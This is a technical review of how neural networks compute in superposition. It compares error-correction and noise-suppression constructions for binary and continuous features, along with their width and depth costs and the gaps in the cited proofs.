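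*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the difference between the two limits to the exact binary values that the threshold restores. It argues that the earlier construction passes on a residual error that the next correction has to absorb. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the staircase also returns its neurons to exact values. The representation and the way of counting errors matter too. Hänni and colleagues allow for an error of ε in all m estimates. In Adler and Shavit's representation, a few estimates can be off by as much as 1/log m, which would be far too large for the staircase if every estimate were off by that much. But most absent features share no neuron with an active one, so their estimates are exactly 0. Adler and Shavit's proof uses this by counting how many estimates are wrong. Shi and colleagues note that two bounds that seem to conflict often differ in the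 decoder they allow, the distribution of feature values they assume or the error they permit.

### When noise is too large for a threshold

Adler and Shavit give each AND its own random set of neurons and write both inputs onto that set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a value of 1 only where both inputs are active. The network then averages over the set, writes the result onto new neurons and applies the threshold.

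This works well if each input feeds only a few ANDs. An input that feeds many needs a different arrangement, and two such inputs together can cause more noise than the threshold can remove. In the extreme case, an input feeds more than √m′ of the m′ ANDs. If two such inputs are active, a constant fraction of the neurons in that part of the network switch on, and many outputs would wrongly become 1.

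Adler and Shavit add a neuron that detects this situation. It sums these heavily used inputs with a bias of −1, so it is positive only if at least two of them are active. When it is positive, it pushes all the outputs of that part of the network far below zero, and the next ReLU turns them into exact zeros. A separate part of the network computes the correct AND of the two heavily used inputs.

The safeguard works only if at most two inputs are active. With a third, the network could also discard correct results. To allow up to s active inputs, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the computation, each with a random half of the inputs, so that every active pair appears in at least one copy without any other active input. The number of copies is of order s × 2^s × log m, so the AND computation remains in superposition only while s is at most of order log m′, a limit that does not apply to the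 threshold itself.

### What the proofs assume

Both methods depend on features being binary. A staircase would round a feature value of 0.3 to 0 and a value of 0.7 to 1, erasing the information in those values. A longer staircase could preserve more whole-number levels, but each additional pair of positive and negative steps would require four more ReLUs. A continuous value has no exact level to round to, so it needs a different kind of error correction. Hänni and colleagues leave multi-level and continuous features to future work.

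A second assumption is that each layer writes the features onto a newly chosen random set of neurons. This matters beyond the proof, because reusing the same connections can amplify a disturbance. Suppose D = 10,000, s = 4 and m = 50,000, and one neuron has a disturbance δ. The neuron contributes to the read-offs of 250 features and changes each by δ/50. If the layer wrote these features back with the same connections and signs, all 250 changes would return to the same neuron and add up to 5δ. In general, the disturbance would grow by a factor of m/D before the rounding.

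With new random connections, the changes go to different neurons with random signs. The disturbances on all the neurons then add up to a typical noise of only √(m/D) × δ, or about 2.2δ. This noise grows in the same way as the factor √(Tw/D) for small circuits, and Linsefors and Bushnaq reshuffle their circuits at every layer for a similar reason. Training does not draw new random connections for each layer, so a trained network would have to learn representations that are sufficiently unrelated from one layer to the next. A residual stream makes this harder, because a feature keeps its direction there until a later layer rewrites it.

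The theorem for deep circuits also allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The proof draws the weights at random and shows that, for any fixed input, only a negligible fraction of weight choices fail. If s is constant, there are fewer than m^s possible inputs, which is few enough that some choice of weights works for all of them. If s grows like a power of m, there are too many inputs for this argument, and a network with fixed weights may always fail on some of them. Someone who knew the weights could search for such an input, although the proof does cover inputs that an adversary picks before the weights are drawn.

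Adler and Shavit avoid all errors when at most two inputs are active. They build a layer at random, test it on every pair of inputs, and start again if it makes a mistake. This procedure proves that an error-free network exists, but a million inputs would require testing about 500 billion pairs. It also does not show how ordinary training would find such a network.

The proof by Hänni and colleagues is incomplete in places. It describes the correction layer's staircase as running from −2 to 2, but a later step assumes that the staircase's output never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A sentence about the final error is also unfinished. These gaps are easy to fill because the preceding lines already contain the estimates the conclusion needs.

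The proof for the AND layer has a more serious gap. Some features may feed many more gates than others, so the proof divides the gates into groups in which the features on each side feed similar numbers of gates. The sentence giving the number of groups needed is unfinished. Sorting the features by the number of gates they feed, in powers of two, can repair this step. But the proof then gives each of the a features on one side of a group its own D/a neurons, and must choose about √D/s of them. There are too few neurons for this if a is larger than s√D.

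Adler and Shavit's separate proof makes the main result unlikely to be wrong when few features are active, because their construction handles features with any mixture of loads and needs a smaller width when m is large. The proof offers less support for larger s, because the number of copies it needs more than doubles with each additional active feature. The claim that the width only has to grow with s² therefore depends on the unfinished proof.

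## How can noise be suppressed when the values are not binary?

Rounding works only for values that have exact levels to round to, and a continuous value such as an angle has none. But on any given input, most circuits in a large network are inactive, and an inactive circuit's correct values are known to be zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq's 2025 construction holds the inactive circuits at zero and does not correct errors in the active ones. This is noise suppression, which stops error from passing on but does not restore values it has already changed.

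### Laying out the circuits

Each layer of the large network has one block of neurons for each of the w positions in a circuit, so two neurons of the same circuit never collide. This matters because the neurons of one circuit tend to be active together.

Each circuit neuron has S copies in its block. The weights into each copy have the same sign as the original neuron's weights, so without interference the ReLU acts on each copy exactly as it would on the original.

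Linsefors and Bushnaq space each circuit's copies evenly and choose the spacings by their prime factors to guarantee that two circuits share at most one neuron per block. With S = 3, for example, one circuit could use neurons 0, 5 and 10 of a block, and another could use three neurons spaced 7 apart. Any two neurons are 5 or 10 apart in the first circuit and 7 or 14 apart in the second, so the circuits cannot share two neurons. Circuits with the same spacing get separate neurons.

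The rule also limits S, because no two circuits can use the same pair of neurons. A circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs in a block, which gives

S(S − 1) ≤ (D/w)(D/w − 1)/T.

In the running example, with D = 10,000, T = 25,000, w = 4 and z = 5, the bound allows at most S = 16, and it is looser for wider networks. The prime-number procedure does not reach this bound and could not place all 25,000 circuits at the example's S = 10, so the example assumes a somewhat better allocation.

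Finally, a random permutation at every layer assigns each circuit a set of neurons. Without it, leaks would return directly to the active circuits they came from.

### Three sources of error

Each network neuron in the example adds up the inputs of about 100 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq split the resulting error in a circuit's read-off into three parts.

The embedding overlap error is the leak from the correct values of active circuits. Its typical size is √(zw/D), or 0.045, on an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)w/D), or 0.04, on an active one.

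The propagation error comes from the previous layer's errors, which the weights of all T circuits pass on. It is the largest of the three errors, and it would grow by a factor of √(Tw/D) per layer if every neuron passed it on.

The ReLU activation error arises when a disturbance switches a neuron on or off. Suppose a neuron should receive 0.1 but a disturbance of −0.3 brings its input to −0.2. It outputs 0 instead of 0.1, so the error is 0.1, while the other two parts already include the full 0.3. If the correct input is −0.1 and the disturbance is 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 0, and the error is again less than 0.3. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so an estimate that counts every disturbance in full needs no extra allowance for wrong switching.

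### Closing the neurons that no active circuit uses

The construction reduces the propagation error by using the flat part of the ReLU. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that an inactive circuit is robust to noise, meaning that its neurons in the next layer stay at zero if the error on its values is small enough. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly zero, so it passes no error on.

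Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that a negative bias turns small positive interference into negative interference, which a ReLU then removes. They used this to clean up a final read-off, and Adler and Shavit used it on the entries of a binary vector that should be 0. In this construction, it works inside a network whose active values are continuous.

The neurons of active circuits have to stay open, because they carry the signal. In the example, the five active circuits use 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 of the 10,000 neurons, so noise can pass through only 2% of the layer. The effect differs between the routes that an error can take:

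- An active circuit's own error stays about the same size from one layer to the next, because all its neurons are open.
- Error from the inactive circuits reaches an active circuit with the full factor √(Tw/D), or 3.2, for the same reason.
- Error can flow from one inactive circuit to another only if the neuron they share is among the open 2%. This cuts the factor for the mean square from 10 to 0.2, so the error shrinks to less than half its size with each layer.

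For the last route, Linsefors and Bushnaq use an approximation that gives a mean square factor of zTw²/D², or 0.02. This is too small by a factor of S, because the approximation does not require the two inactive circuits and the active one to meet at the same neuron. In the example, both this value and the corrected one are well below 1, so the error in inactive circuits does not build up with either. It consists mostly of new overlap from the current layer and stays near √(zw/D).

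An active circuit, in contrast, receives new noise at every layer and loses none of the old. Each layer from the second onwards adds an error of √(Tw/D) × √(zw/D), or 0.14. The reshuffle makes these contributions roughly independent, so their mean squares add. The typical error of an active circuit at layer l is therefore

√((l − 1)zTw²/D²).

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits | Without suppression |
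|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.42 | signal lost |
| 51 | 0.045 | 1.0 | signal lost |

The signal now lasts until about layer 51 instead of layer 4. It still disappears eventually, because no layer restores the active values. Because of the square root, a network with twice as many layers can hold about half as many circuits for the same final error.

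The estimate of layer 51 is optimistic because the formula keeps only the largest term. Errors on active circuits leak into inactive ones just as correct values do, so once these errors are as large as the signal, the inactive circuits receive twice as much noise (in mean square). When this leak and the overlap between active circuits are included, the error reaches 1 at around layer 30.

### The worst case and the number of circuits

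The typical error is 0.14, but errors can be much larger for particular circuits and inputs. In the worst case, an inactive circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit, and its overlap error can reach z/S, or 0.5 in the example. This worst case is the reason for using several copies.

The noise that returns from inactive circuits has many small sources, so Linsefors and Bushnaq treat it as normally distributed. They then estimate its largest value across all possible inputs. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 5 active circuits out of 25,000, and each choice has five read-offs, which makes about 4 × 10²⁰ draws. The largest of that many draws lies about 9.7 standard deviations from the mean. At layer 2 the standard deviation is 0.14, so the largest error is about 1.4, and for some inputs at least one circuit has already lost its signal.

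The draws are not fully independent, because the positions of the circuits are the same for every input. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that this matters little when z is much smaller than T, since different inputs then share few error contributions.

The logarithm of the number of draws is roughly z log T. For the worst error to stay below the signal, z²Tw² log T / D² therefore has to be small. Leaving out logarithms and constants, this limits the number of circuits to about

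T ≈ D²/(z²w²).

For the example's width, the formula gives 250,000 circuits. Restoring the logarithm and the factor of 2 from the rule for the largest draw reduces this to about 14,000 at layer 2, and to fewer in deeper networks. Those 14,000 circuits would still have 56,000 neurons in total, more than five times as many as the network.

The limit can be understood by counting weights. Each layer of the circuits has Tw² weights in total, while a layer of the network has D². The network's weights have to specify what every circuit does, so the circuits cannot have more weights in total than the network, whatever the embedding. The network can hold far more circuits if it only stores their values without computing on them. Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula for this case, e^(D/(8zw))/w, allows on the order of 10²⁶ circuits in the example, again leaving out the unknown constant.

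### Making an inactive circuit tolerate noise

Everything so far depends on inactive circuits staying at zero despite small errors. Many useful circuits do not have this property. A rotation, for example, turns a small false vector into another false vector of the same length.

The equations of the 2025 construction cannot provide the tolerance for small errors, because they contain no biases. Without a bias, if a small error gives a neuron a negative input, the opposite error gives it a positive input and switches it on. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that the circuits need a negative bias and say that two extra neurons per circuit can provide the tolerance, but they leave the details to a later post.

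That post, *rotations in superposition*, supplies the details for circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector. Each circuit also carries an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. Let r be one coordinate of the rotated vector, which has a length of at most 1. The circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

If the on-indicator α is 1, it outweighs the negative bias, and this equals ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which is r. If α is 0, the bias makes the neuron's input r − 1, so the neuron outputs zero unless the false value r exceeds 1.

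The on-indicator itself has to survive the noise in every layer. As copying it with a single ReLU doubles its error each time, the circuit uses two:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This is the same function as Adler and Shavit's threshold, which is flat below 0.25 and above 0.75. Above 0.75, both neurons are on, so a disturbance shifts both by the same amount and cancels in the difference.

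Each circuit therefore contains one binary value that the network corrects, and this value controls whether noise can enter the continuous ones. The two extra neurons double the width of a rotation circuit from 2 to 4, which cuts the limit D²/(z²w²) to a quarter. For a circuit of width 20, two extra neurons would reduce the limit by only about 17%.

A simpler method would write all the on-indicators into the network once and copy them from layer to layer without recomputing them. In the comments on *rotations in superposition*, one author agrees that this would protect the indicators better in the test. But it works only if the same circuits stay active throughout, and the test was meant to try a more general method.

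### Noise on a neuron and noise in a read-off

The tolerance of 0.25 looks generous next to an inactive error of 0.045. But 0.045 is the error in the read-off of one circuit, and a ReLU acts on a network neuron, which adds up the false values of all the circuits that use it. In *rotations in superposition*, the circuits on a neuron share one bias, so this bias has to absorb their combined noise. If the signs are random, 100 circuits with a false value of 0.045 each add up to about 0.45. In general, the noise on a neuron is

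√(SzTw²/D²),

which is √S times the noise that remains after averaging S copies.

With a noise of 0.45 and a tolerance of 0.25, about 29% of the neurons that should stay closed would open, so the suppression would fail in the running example. The slow growth shown in the table applies only to networks whose circuits tolerate much more noise.

The 2024 version, *Circuits in Superposition*, calculates the noise on each neuron. Its formula contains a logarithm of the layer width under the square root, and this logarithm equals the number of copies of each circuit neuron. The 2025 version drops the logarithm because it compares the noise tolerance with the error of each circuit separately.

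A larger network solves the problem. If the circuits still have ten times as many neurons in total as the network, with the same S, w and z, then at a width of 250,000, with 625,000 circuits, the noise on a neuron falls to 0.09 and only about one closed neuron in 400 opens. The limit of D²/(z²w²) circuits also still holds up to a constant factor, because the noise on a neuron stays small at that number of circuits if S is a fixed multiple of z.

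Keeping every inactive circuit's false value at or below 0.25, even in the worst case, requires S to be at least 4z. That is 20 in the example, but counting pairs shows that S can be at most 16. With S = 10, about 15 of the 25,000 circuits share neurons with three or more active circuits on a typical input, so their false values can reach 0.3.

### The other assumptions

The earlier post, *Circuits in Superposition*, requires a different kind of robustness, in which noise below a certain size on a small network's neurons changes its later activations only slightly. This limits how sensitive a circuit is to noise, but it does not return an inactive circuit to zero. The 2025 condition is stricter for inactive circuits, which stops their errors from building up.

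Linsefors and Bushnaq also assume that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. The on-indicators break this assumption because every circuit computes its indicator with the same weights, so the errors would add up in the same direction. *Rotations in superposition* therefore splits each circuit's weight matrix into the average over all circuits and that circuit's deviation from it. The deviations go into the network as before, but the average goes in through a separate pattern of connections. These connections are positive between neurons that belong to the same circuit and slightly negative between all others, so that the interference between circuits averages to zero.

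This version needs all circuits in a layer to have the same biases, which can usually be achieved by rescaling the circuits. If some biases are positive and others negative, the circuits need additional neurons, which at most double their width.

Active circuits must not amplify errors, but according to *rotations in superposition*, this only has to hold on average across layers. For instance, a correction step every few layers could reverse the error growth in between. Such a step would need discrete values. The on-indicator already has them, but the rotated vector would have to be limited to a fixed set of angles.

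### Removing the noise completely when one circuit is active

*Ping pong computation in superposition*, a reply to the 2025 construction, avoids noise altogether when z = 1. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, which are identified in the input. While the circuit's values are in one block, the network uses this information to apply a very large negative bias to every block in the next layer except the other block in the pair. Only that block can then be active, and the weights between the two blocks carry out one step of the circuit. The next step sends the values back to the first block.

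No interference reaches the result, and the number of circuits can grow with the square of the number of blocks because each pair of blocks can hold a different circuit. The method does not extend directly to several circuits active at once. A commenter notes that its setting is also unusually favourable. The input could contain a code for the circuit's weights, and the network could then run any circuit with one general-purpose emulator, without storing the circuits.

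*Ping pong computation in superposition* argues for requiring zero error because a neural network can greatly amplify a small change in its input. Any bound that allows noise in the middle layers can therefore have very bad hidden constants. The noise on single neurons in the running example supports this, since the growth formula predicts dozens of usable layers at a size where the suppression fails.

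### Sparse connections without sparse activations

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons in a network that computes in superposition over several layers. The neurons of an active circuit have to let its signal through, and any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. If each circuit neuron in the example had a copy on all 2,500 neurons of its block, a single active circuit would let noise through the whole layer, and the error would again grow by the full factor √(Tw/D). Preventing that growth would require a completely different way of removing noise. They think this would be difficult with multilayer perceptrons alone, but leave open whether other parts of a language model could help, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector.

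They do not predict that few neurons are active at once. The basic construction would suggest this, as only 2% of the neurons are open in the example, whereas Linsefors and Bushnaq put the activation rate of the neurons in GPT-2's multilayer perceptrons at about 20%. But a pair of ReLUs can block noise while both are on. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on. A network could embed its circuits in such pairs instead of single neurons, and many neurons would then be active without passing on any noise. The pairs need not be wasteful either, because a circuit that can use f directly may need fewer units. A high activation rate is therefore no evidence against this kind of suppression. A test would have to look at the weights and count how many neurons each circuit connects to.

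There is little evidence from trained networks. Linda Linsefors trained models with one layer of computation and found that the circuits connected sparsely only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. In a later post on loss functions, she and Phil report that the network used almost as few neurons per circuit as it could and did not seem to maintain superposition. She had expected it to balance low noise against the ability to tell circuits apart.

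Linda and Phil blame the mean squared error loss that Linda used to train the models. Suppose a network must store three features in two neurons, with exactly one feature active at a time. If it stores two features perfectly and ignores the third, its squared error, summed over the three outputs, averages 1/3. If it arranges all three as the corners of an equilateral triangle, the best linear reading also has an error of 1/3. The loss doesn't favour superposition, so even slightly lower noise without superposition can lead the network to avoid it. The experiment supports the claim that noise favours sparse connections, but it does not show that a network would use them while keeping its circuits in superposition.

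Experiments without added noise give mixed results. *Compressed Computation* found dense circuits in a small network trained on the universal AND. This does not contradict the prediction, because a single layer receives no noise from earlier layers. But *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found a sparse code over the neurons in another single-layer network, trained to compute the ReLU of each continuous input. Its loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Sparse connections can therefore arise without noise from earlier layers, so finding them in a deeper network would not by itself show that the network uses them to suppress noise.

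## How much width and depth does correction cost?

Correction adds depth because the network needs extra layers to restore its values. It can also require more width, because each neuron in these layers adds up errors from many features and works only if the total error is small enough. The known constructions for binary features increase depth by a small constant factor. When few features are active, most of the width would be needed even without correction, because the weights have to encode which gates the network computes.

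*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise widths. Its result on residual streams appeared earlier under the title *The Ball and the Box*. The widths count only the dimensions of the stored vector and exclude the units that read it, of which there is one per gate.

In the table, m is the number of input features for a single layer that computes all pairwise ANDs, and the number of gates per layer for a deep circuit. K is again the largest number of features active in the residual stream before any read, and Q is the total number of reads.

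| Construction | What it computes | Width | Extra layers | Error criterion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, random subsets | All pairwise ANDs, one layer | Õ(m^(2/3)) | None | Every read-off within ε | Fixed s |
| Hänni and colleagues, random weights | All pairwise ANDs, one layer | Any fixed power of m | None, or two to equalise vector lengths | Every read-off within about 1/√D | Fixed s |
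| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits | m chosen gates per layer | Õ(m^(2/3) s²) | One per layer of gates | Right on all but a negligible fraction of inputs | At most s active values in each layer |
| Adler and Shavit, deep circuits | m chosen ANDs per layer | Order √m log m | A constant number per layer of gates | No errors | At most two active inputs; s active inputs add a factor of s × 2^s × log m |
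| Li and colleagues, one layer | All pairwise ANDs | 2 to 16 times s log m | None | Expected errors vanish, or every output is right | Random inputs, one unit per gate |
| Li and colleagues, deep circuits | Any threshold gates with few inputs | Order K log Q | None | Every gate is right | A new random direction for each output, one unit per gate |
| Linsefors and Bushnaq | T small circuits over several layers | About zw√T, growing with the square root of the depth | None | Error stays below the signal | Inactive circuits tolerate noise |

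### Two widths for one uncorrected layer

For the universal AND on superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues state a width of m^(2/3) in the abstract and √m in the theorem. The two widths have different origins, and m^(2/3) agrees with the earlier noise calculation for random subsets.

The appendix derives the smaller width from a theorem about a chosen list of gates, where m counts gates instead of inputs. The theorem requires ε²mD√(D/s) to be below about 1. No network in superposition can meet this condition, because an incoming error of √(s/D) alone makes the left side m√(sD). The condition is probably a misprint. Dividing by D instead of multiplying by it fits the construction in the proof, and m gates then need a width of order m^(2/3). But all pairs of n inputs make about n²/2 gates, so even the corrected theorem cannot give a width of √n. It gives about n^(4/3), which is more than one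 neuron per input.

The layer with random weights does support the smaller width. According to a corollary in the same paper, if s is fixed, such a layer of width D can represent all pairwise ANDs of superposed features with an error of about 1/√D, even when the number of features is D², D¹⁰ or any other fixed power of D. A width of √m, or even m^(1/10), is therefore enough for m features.

This layer can be so narrow because it does not have to reproduce a given wiring. With the random subsets, a neuron computes the sum of particular features by adding their read-offs, including the small errors from thousands of absent features. A neuron with random weights instead takes a weighted sum of the stored vector itself, which contains only the s active features, so absent features contribute nothing. Interference appears only when a later layer reads off the ANDs.

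Some encoding and some layer of width √m therefore probably exist, as claimed, but the wiring in the paper's proof sketch needs a width of m^(2/3).

### The price of choosing gates and correcting them

Correction doubles the depth of Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits. It is also why the width D must grow as about the 2/3 power of the number of features, because the rounding works for at most about D^1.5 features.

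Rounding takes eight ReLUs per value, so a network with only W ReLUs per layer can round only D = W/8 values. This lowers the limit of D^1.5 features by a constant factor of 8^1.5, or about 23.

Suppose a layer has a million gates, of which two are active, and even the noisiest neuron has to round correctly. If the noise is normally distributed and the other hidden constants are 1, D has to be about 780,000, which takes 6.2 million ReLUs. Using one neuron per gate would take only a million. By a similar estimate, Adler and Shavit's threshold could handle a million features with about 41,000 neurons, though that estimate is based on the average noise instead of the worst.

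A network could avoid correction by avoiding depth. Hänni and colleagues show that a single layer can represent the outputs of a circuit of depth L, since each output is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs. But the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. If each neuron reads each feature with probability p, a group of n features shares only about pⁿD of the D neurons, so sharing at least one requires p to be at least D^(−1/n). A circuit of depth 5 can require ANDs of 32 inputs, and with D = 10,000 each neuron would then have to read at least 75% of the features.

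### Why Adler and Shavit's exponent is smaller

Adler and Shavit's network also computes m chosen ANDs in each layer of a deep circuit, but with a width of order √m log m. The exponent is smaller because the network spreads each feature over far fewer neurons.

Let n be the number of neurons that carry each feature. If the signs are random, a read-off has a mean square error of about s/D, whatever n is. A neuron in the next layer adds up about nm/D read-offs, so its noise has a mean square of

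nms/D².

For a fixed amount of noise, the layer can handle about D²/(ns) features, so a smaller n leaves room for more of them.

The minimum n depends on whether the encoding can be designed for the specific gates. A universal AND with random subsets relies on chance for any two features to share neurons, so n must be at least about √D. This limits the number of features to about D^1.5 for a fixed s.

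If the list of gates is known when the network is built, each gate's inputs can be placed on the same neurons deliberately rather than by chance. Adler and Shavit assign each gate about log m neurons and write both of its inputs onto exactly those neurons. They call these sets of neurons output channels, as opposed to input channels, which give each input one code to reuse in all its pairings. With output channels, the number of features can grow almost as fast as D².

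A fitted encoding works only for the circuit it was made for. An input that feeds three gates needs three sets of neurons, and the previous layer has to write it onto all of them. Adler and Shavit treat inputs as heavily used, and handle them separately, when they feed more than m^(1/4) gates, where m is the total number of gates. For a million gates, that threshold is about 32.

Hänni and colleagues also give each chosen gate its own neurons, but they use about √(D/s) per gate, which keeps the exponent at 2/3. In return, a single unlucky overlap has little effect on a read-off, and the width grows only with s², whereas Adler and Shavit's width includes a factor of s × 2^s × log m. If we ignore logarithms and powers of s, Adler and Shavit's network is narrower only while 2^s is below m^(1/6), which allows about five active features for a billion gates.

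Both designs have similar depth. In Adler and Shavit's simplest case, where each input feeds only one gate, one ReLU layer computes the ANDs and two more layers rewrite and threshold the results. The rounding design needs two layers, but they are wider.

Adler and Shavit proved that computing m gates takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, with or without correction. For two active features, correction can therefore account for at most a factor of √(log m) in the width of their construction and about m^(1/6) in that of Hänni and colleagues. For a million gates, these factors are about 4 and 10, ignoring constants. Similarly, a network needs a width of at least w√T just to hold the weights of T small circuits of width w, so under the limit of D²/(z²w²) circuits, noise adds at most a factor of z and some logarithms.

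### How many dimensions one layer of ANDs needs

For a simpler task, Li and colleagues calculate the constants that the Õ notation leaves out. A network stores m binary features along random directions and computes all their pairwise ANDs with threshold units. Exactly s features, chosen at random, are active. The gate for each pair adds the two features' read-offs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold.

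Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. The interference on the sum has a mean square of about 2s/D. A pair with one active feature goes wrong if this interference exceeds 1/2, which has a probability of roughly e^(−D/(16s)). There are about sm such pairs, so the expected number of errors is about

sm × e^(−D/(16s)).

It vanishes once D exceeds 16 s log(sm), which is close to 16 s log m if log s is much smaller than log m.

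A higher threshold reduces the necessary width. Pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so they have more chances to produce an error and need a larger margin. In the limit, their margin is nearly the whole distance from 1 to 2. Doubling their margin divides the necessary width by four.

| What the network must achieve | Threshold | Width, in units of s log m, if log s is much smaller than log m | Width in the same units if m = s⁴ |
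|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors vanishes | 1.5 | 16 | 20 |
| Every output is almost always right | 1.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected number of errors vanishes | Optimised | 4 | 13.3 |
| Every output is almost always right | Optimised | 2 | 12.5 |

The last column corresponds, for example, to 32 active features out of about a million. At this ratio, the best threshold still saves about a third of the width, but the choice of error criterion makes little difference. Li and colleagues tested the threshold's effect with s = 1,024, m = s⁴ and a width of about 370,000. A network with an adjusted threshold got every gate right in 3,984 of 4,096 simulated draws, while one with a threshold of 1.5 did so in 2.

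The two criteria differ because the gates share their read-offs. The sm pairs with one active feature use only s active read-offs and m − s inactive ones, and the worst pair combines the largest error from each group. If s is small compared with m, the largest error among the active features is small too, so most of the worst pair's error comes from the inactive feature. The largest error among the inactive features is about √(2 log m) × √(s/D). Keeping this below 1/2 takes a width of 8 s log m, half the width needed under the criterion based on the expected number of errors.

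The expected number of errors stays high for longer because errors cluster. In rare draws, one active feature has an unusually large read-off, and many gates that pair it with an inactive feature fail together. These draws barely change the probability of an error-free result, but they account for most of the average. In an extreme simulated case with s = 1,024 and m = s⁶⁴, all 4,096 draws were free of errors at a width where the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

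For a deep network, the probability that every output is right is usually the more relevant criterion, because the next layer receives one set of outputs rather than an average over draws.

### Restoring features before combining them

Restoring the features first can reduce the width of the stored vector. A network could use one threshold unit per feature to decide whether it is present, then compute exact ANDs of these decisions instead of adding two noisy read-offs. For m = s⁴, Li and colleagues find that this requires a stored vector of width 4.5 s log m, compared with 12.5 s log m for the best direct reading.

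The direct gate needs more width because its threshold has to separate the sum of the two smallest active read-offs from the sum of the largest active read-off and the largest inactive one. The errors of three active read-offs and one inactive read-off therefore reduce the gap. If each feature has its own threshold, only one active and one inactive error matter, so less width is needed. This saving disappears when log s is much smaller than log m, because the errors of the active features are then negligible.

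Correction in this form costs one more layer and m more units. It narrows the stored vector but not the layer that reads it.

The width of order s log m is also specific to random linear encodings. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that stores s active features in only 2s numbers, from which a single threshold can still read the AND of any pair. Number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

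P(y) = (y − a₁)²(y − a₂)² … (y − aₛ)²,

where a₁ to aₛ are the numbers of the active features. The network stores the coefficients. P(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 otherwise, so features i and j are both active exactly when P(i) + P(j) is below 1/2.

For fixed i and j, this sum is a weighted sum of the stored coefficients plus a constant, so a neuron could compute it. But with a million features and s = 4, a coefficient can be as large as 10⁴⁸, while the decision depends on a difference of 1/2, so even a tiny relative error would make the result wrong. A random linear code uses more dimensions, which give it the noise tolerance that this code lacks.

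### Inputs chosen against the network

The widths in the table assume that the active features are chosen independently of the directions that store them. The errors then have random signs and mostly cancel, so the interference grows like √s. Someone who knew the directions could choose features whose errors all have the same sign, and the interference would then grow like s.

With m random feature directions, the s directions most closely aligned with a given feature each overlap with it by about √(2 log(m/s)/D). For D = 10,000, m = 1,000,000 and s = 20, this is 0.047. If these 20 features are active and the given feature is not, its read-off is about 0.9 instead of 0. Twenty random active features would typically cause an error of only 0.045.

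Keeping s × √(log m/D) below a constant requires a width of order s² log m. Li and colleagues prove that a width of this order is necessary and sufficient for their pairwise gates to be right on every input with at most s active features, if log s is much smaller than log m. They prove necessity only for gates that add the two plain read-offs, so a different decoder might need less width. For the simpler task of recovering features, they cite a proof by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng that a single threshold layer needs nearly the same width with any linear encoding, if s is below √m.

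Counting inputs gives the same result. For all of the roughly m^s possible inputs to be safe at once, the probability of error on each has to be below m^(−s), not just below a fixed power of 1/m. This replaces log m with s log m in the width.

The difference matters for correction because a restoring layer erases only errors within its tolerance. A network wide enough for random inputs can therefore fail in its first layer on a chosen input, and later layers would then restore the wrong values.

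### What another layer costs

If each layer outputs exact zeros and ones, errors no longer multiply from layer to layer. Each additional layer still requires some extra width, because it adds chances for a first error and may leave more active features in the stream.

The composition theorem of Li and colleagues, the source of the K log Q width, covers both effects. A width slightly above K log Q/κ is enough, where 2κ is the smallest squared margin of any gate when its input weights are scaled to length 1. A pairwise AND with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5 has a margin of 1/2. These weights have length √2, so scaling them to length 1 reduces the squared margin from 1/4 to 1/8. This makes κ equal to 1/16 and gives the earlier figure of 16 K log Q.

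The effect of depth depends on whether the network erases outputs it no longer needs. Suppose each layer has a million gates, of which 100 are active. If only the previous layer's outputs remain in the stream, K stays at 100 and depth enters only through log Q. If all outputs remain, K grows by 100 with each layer.

| Layers of gates | Width if old outputs are erased | Width if all outputs are kept |
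|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 260,000 |
| 100 | 29,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 33 million |

With erasure, making the network ten times deeper requires only about 3,700 more dimensions. Suppressing noise without restoring values needs more width in deep networks, because the error on active circuits grows with the square root of the depth and the width has to grow at the same rate. Without erasure, restoring the values still stops errors from multiplying, but the correct values fill the stream, so the width has to grow slightly faster than the depth.

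K also depends on how many outputs each layer activates. If 100 of a million features are active, the universal AND has 4,950 active outputs. With a threshold halfway between the cases, the formulas require a stored vector of about 29,000 dimensions to compute the ANDs, but about 1.1 million dimensions to store all their outputs so that a later layer can read each one. A deep network therefore has to select the gates it needs instead of passing on every pair.

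The theorem relies on a union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of all Q reads in an ideal run. The errors do not have to be independent, but the argument has several limits.

First, the resulting width is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. Adding up error probabilities ignores that gates share read-offs, and ignoring this already doubled the estimate for a single layer with a threshold of 1.5. A sharper bound would have to account for how the outputs of earlier layers make later errors dependent on one another.

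In the proof, a single wrong gate also counts as a failure of the whole network. A network that stored each value redundantly might tolerate some wrong gates and perhaps need less width. Li and colleagues leave this kind of error correction to further analysis, along with reused directions and learned correlations between features.

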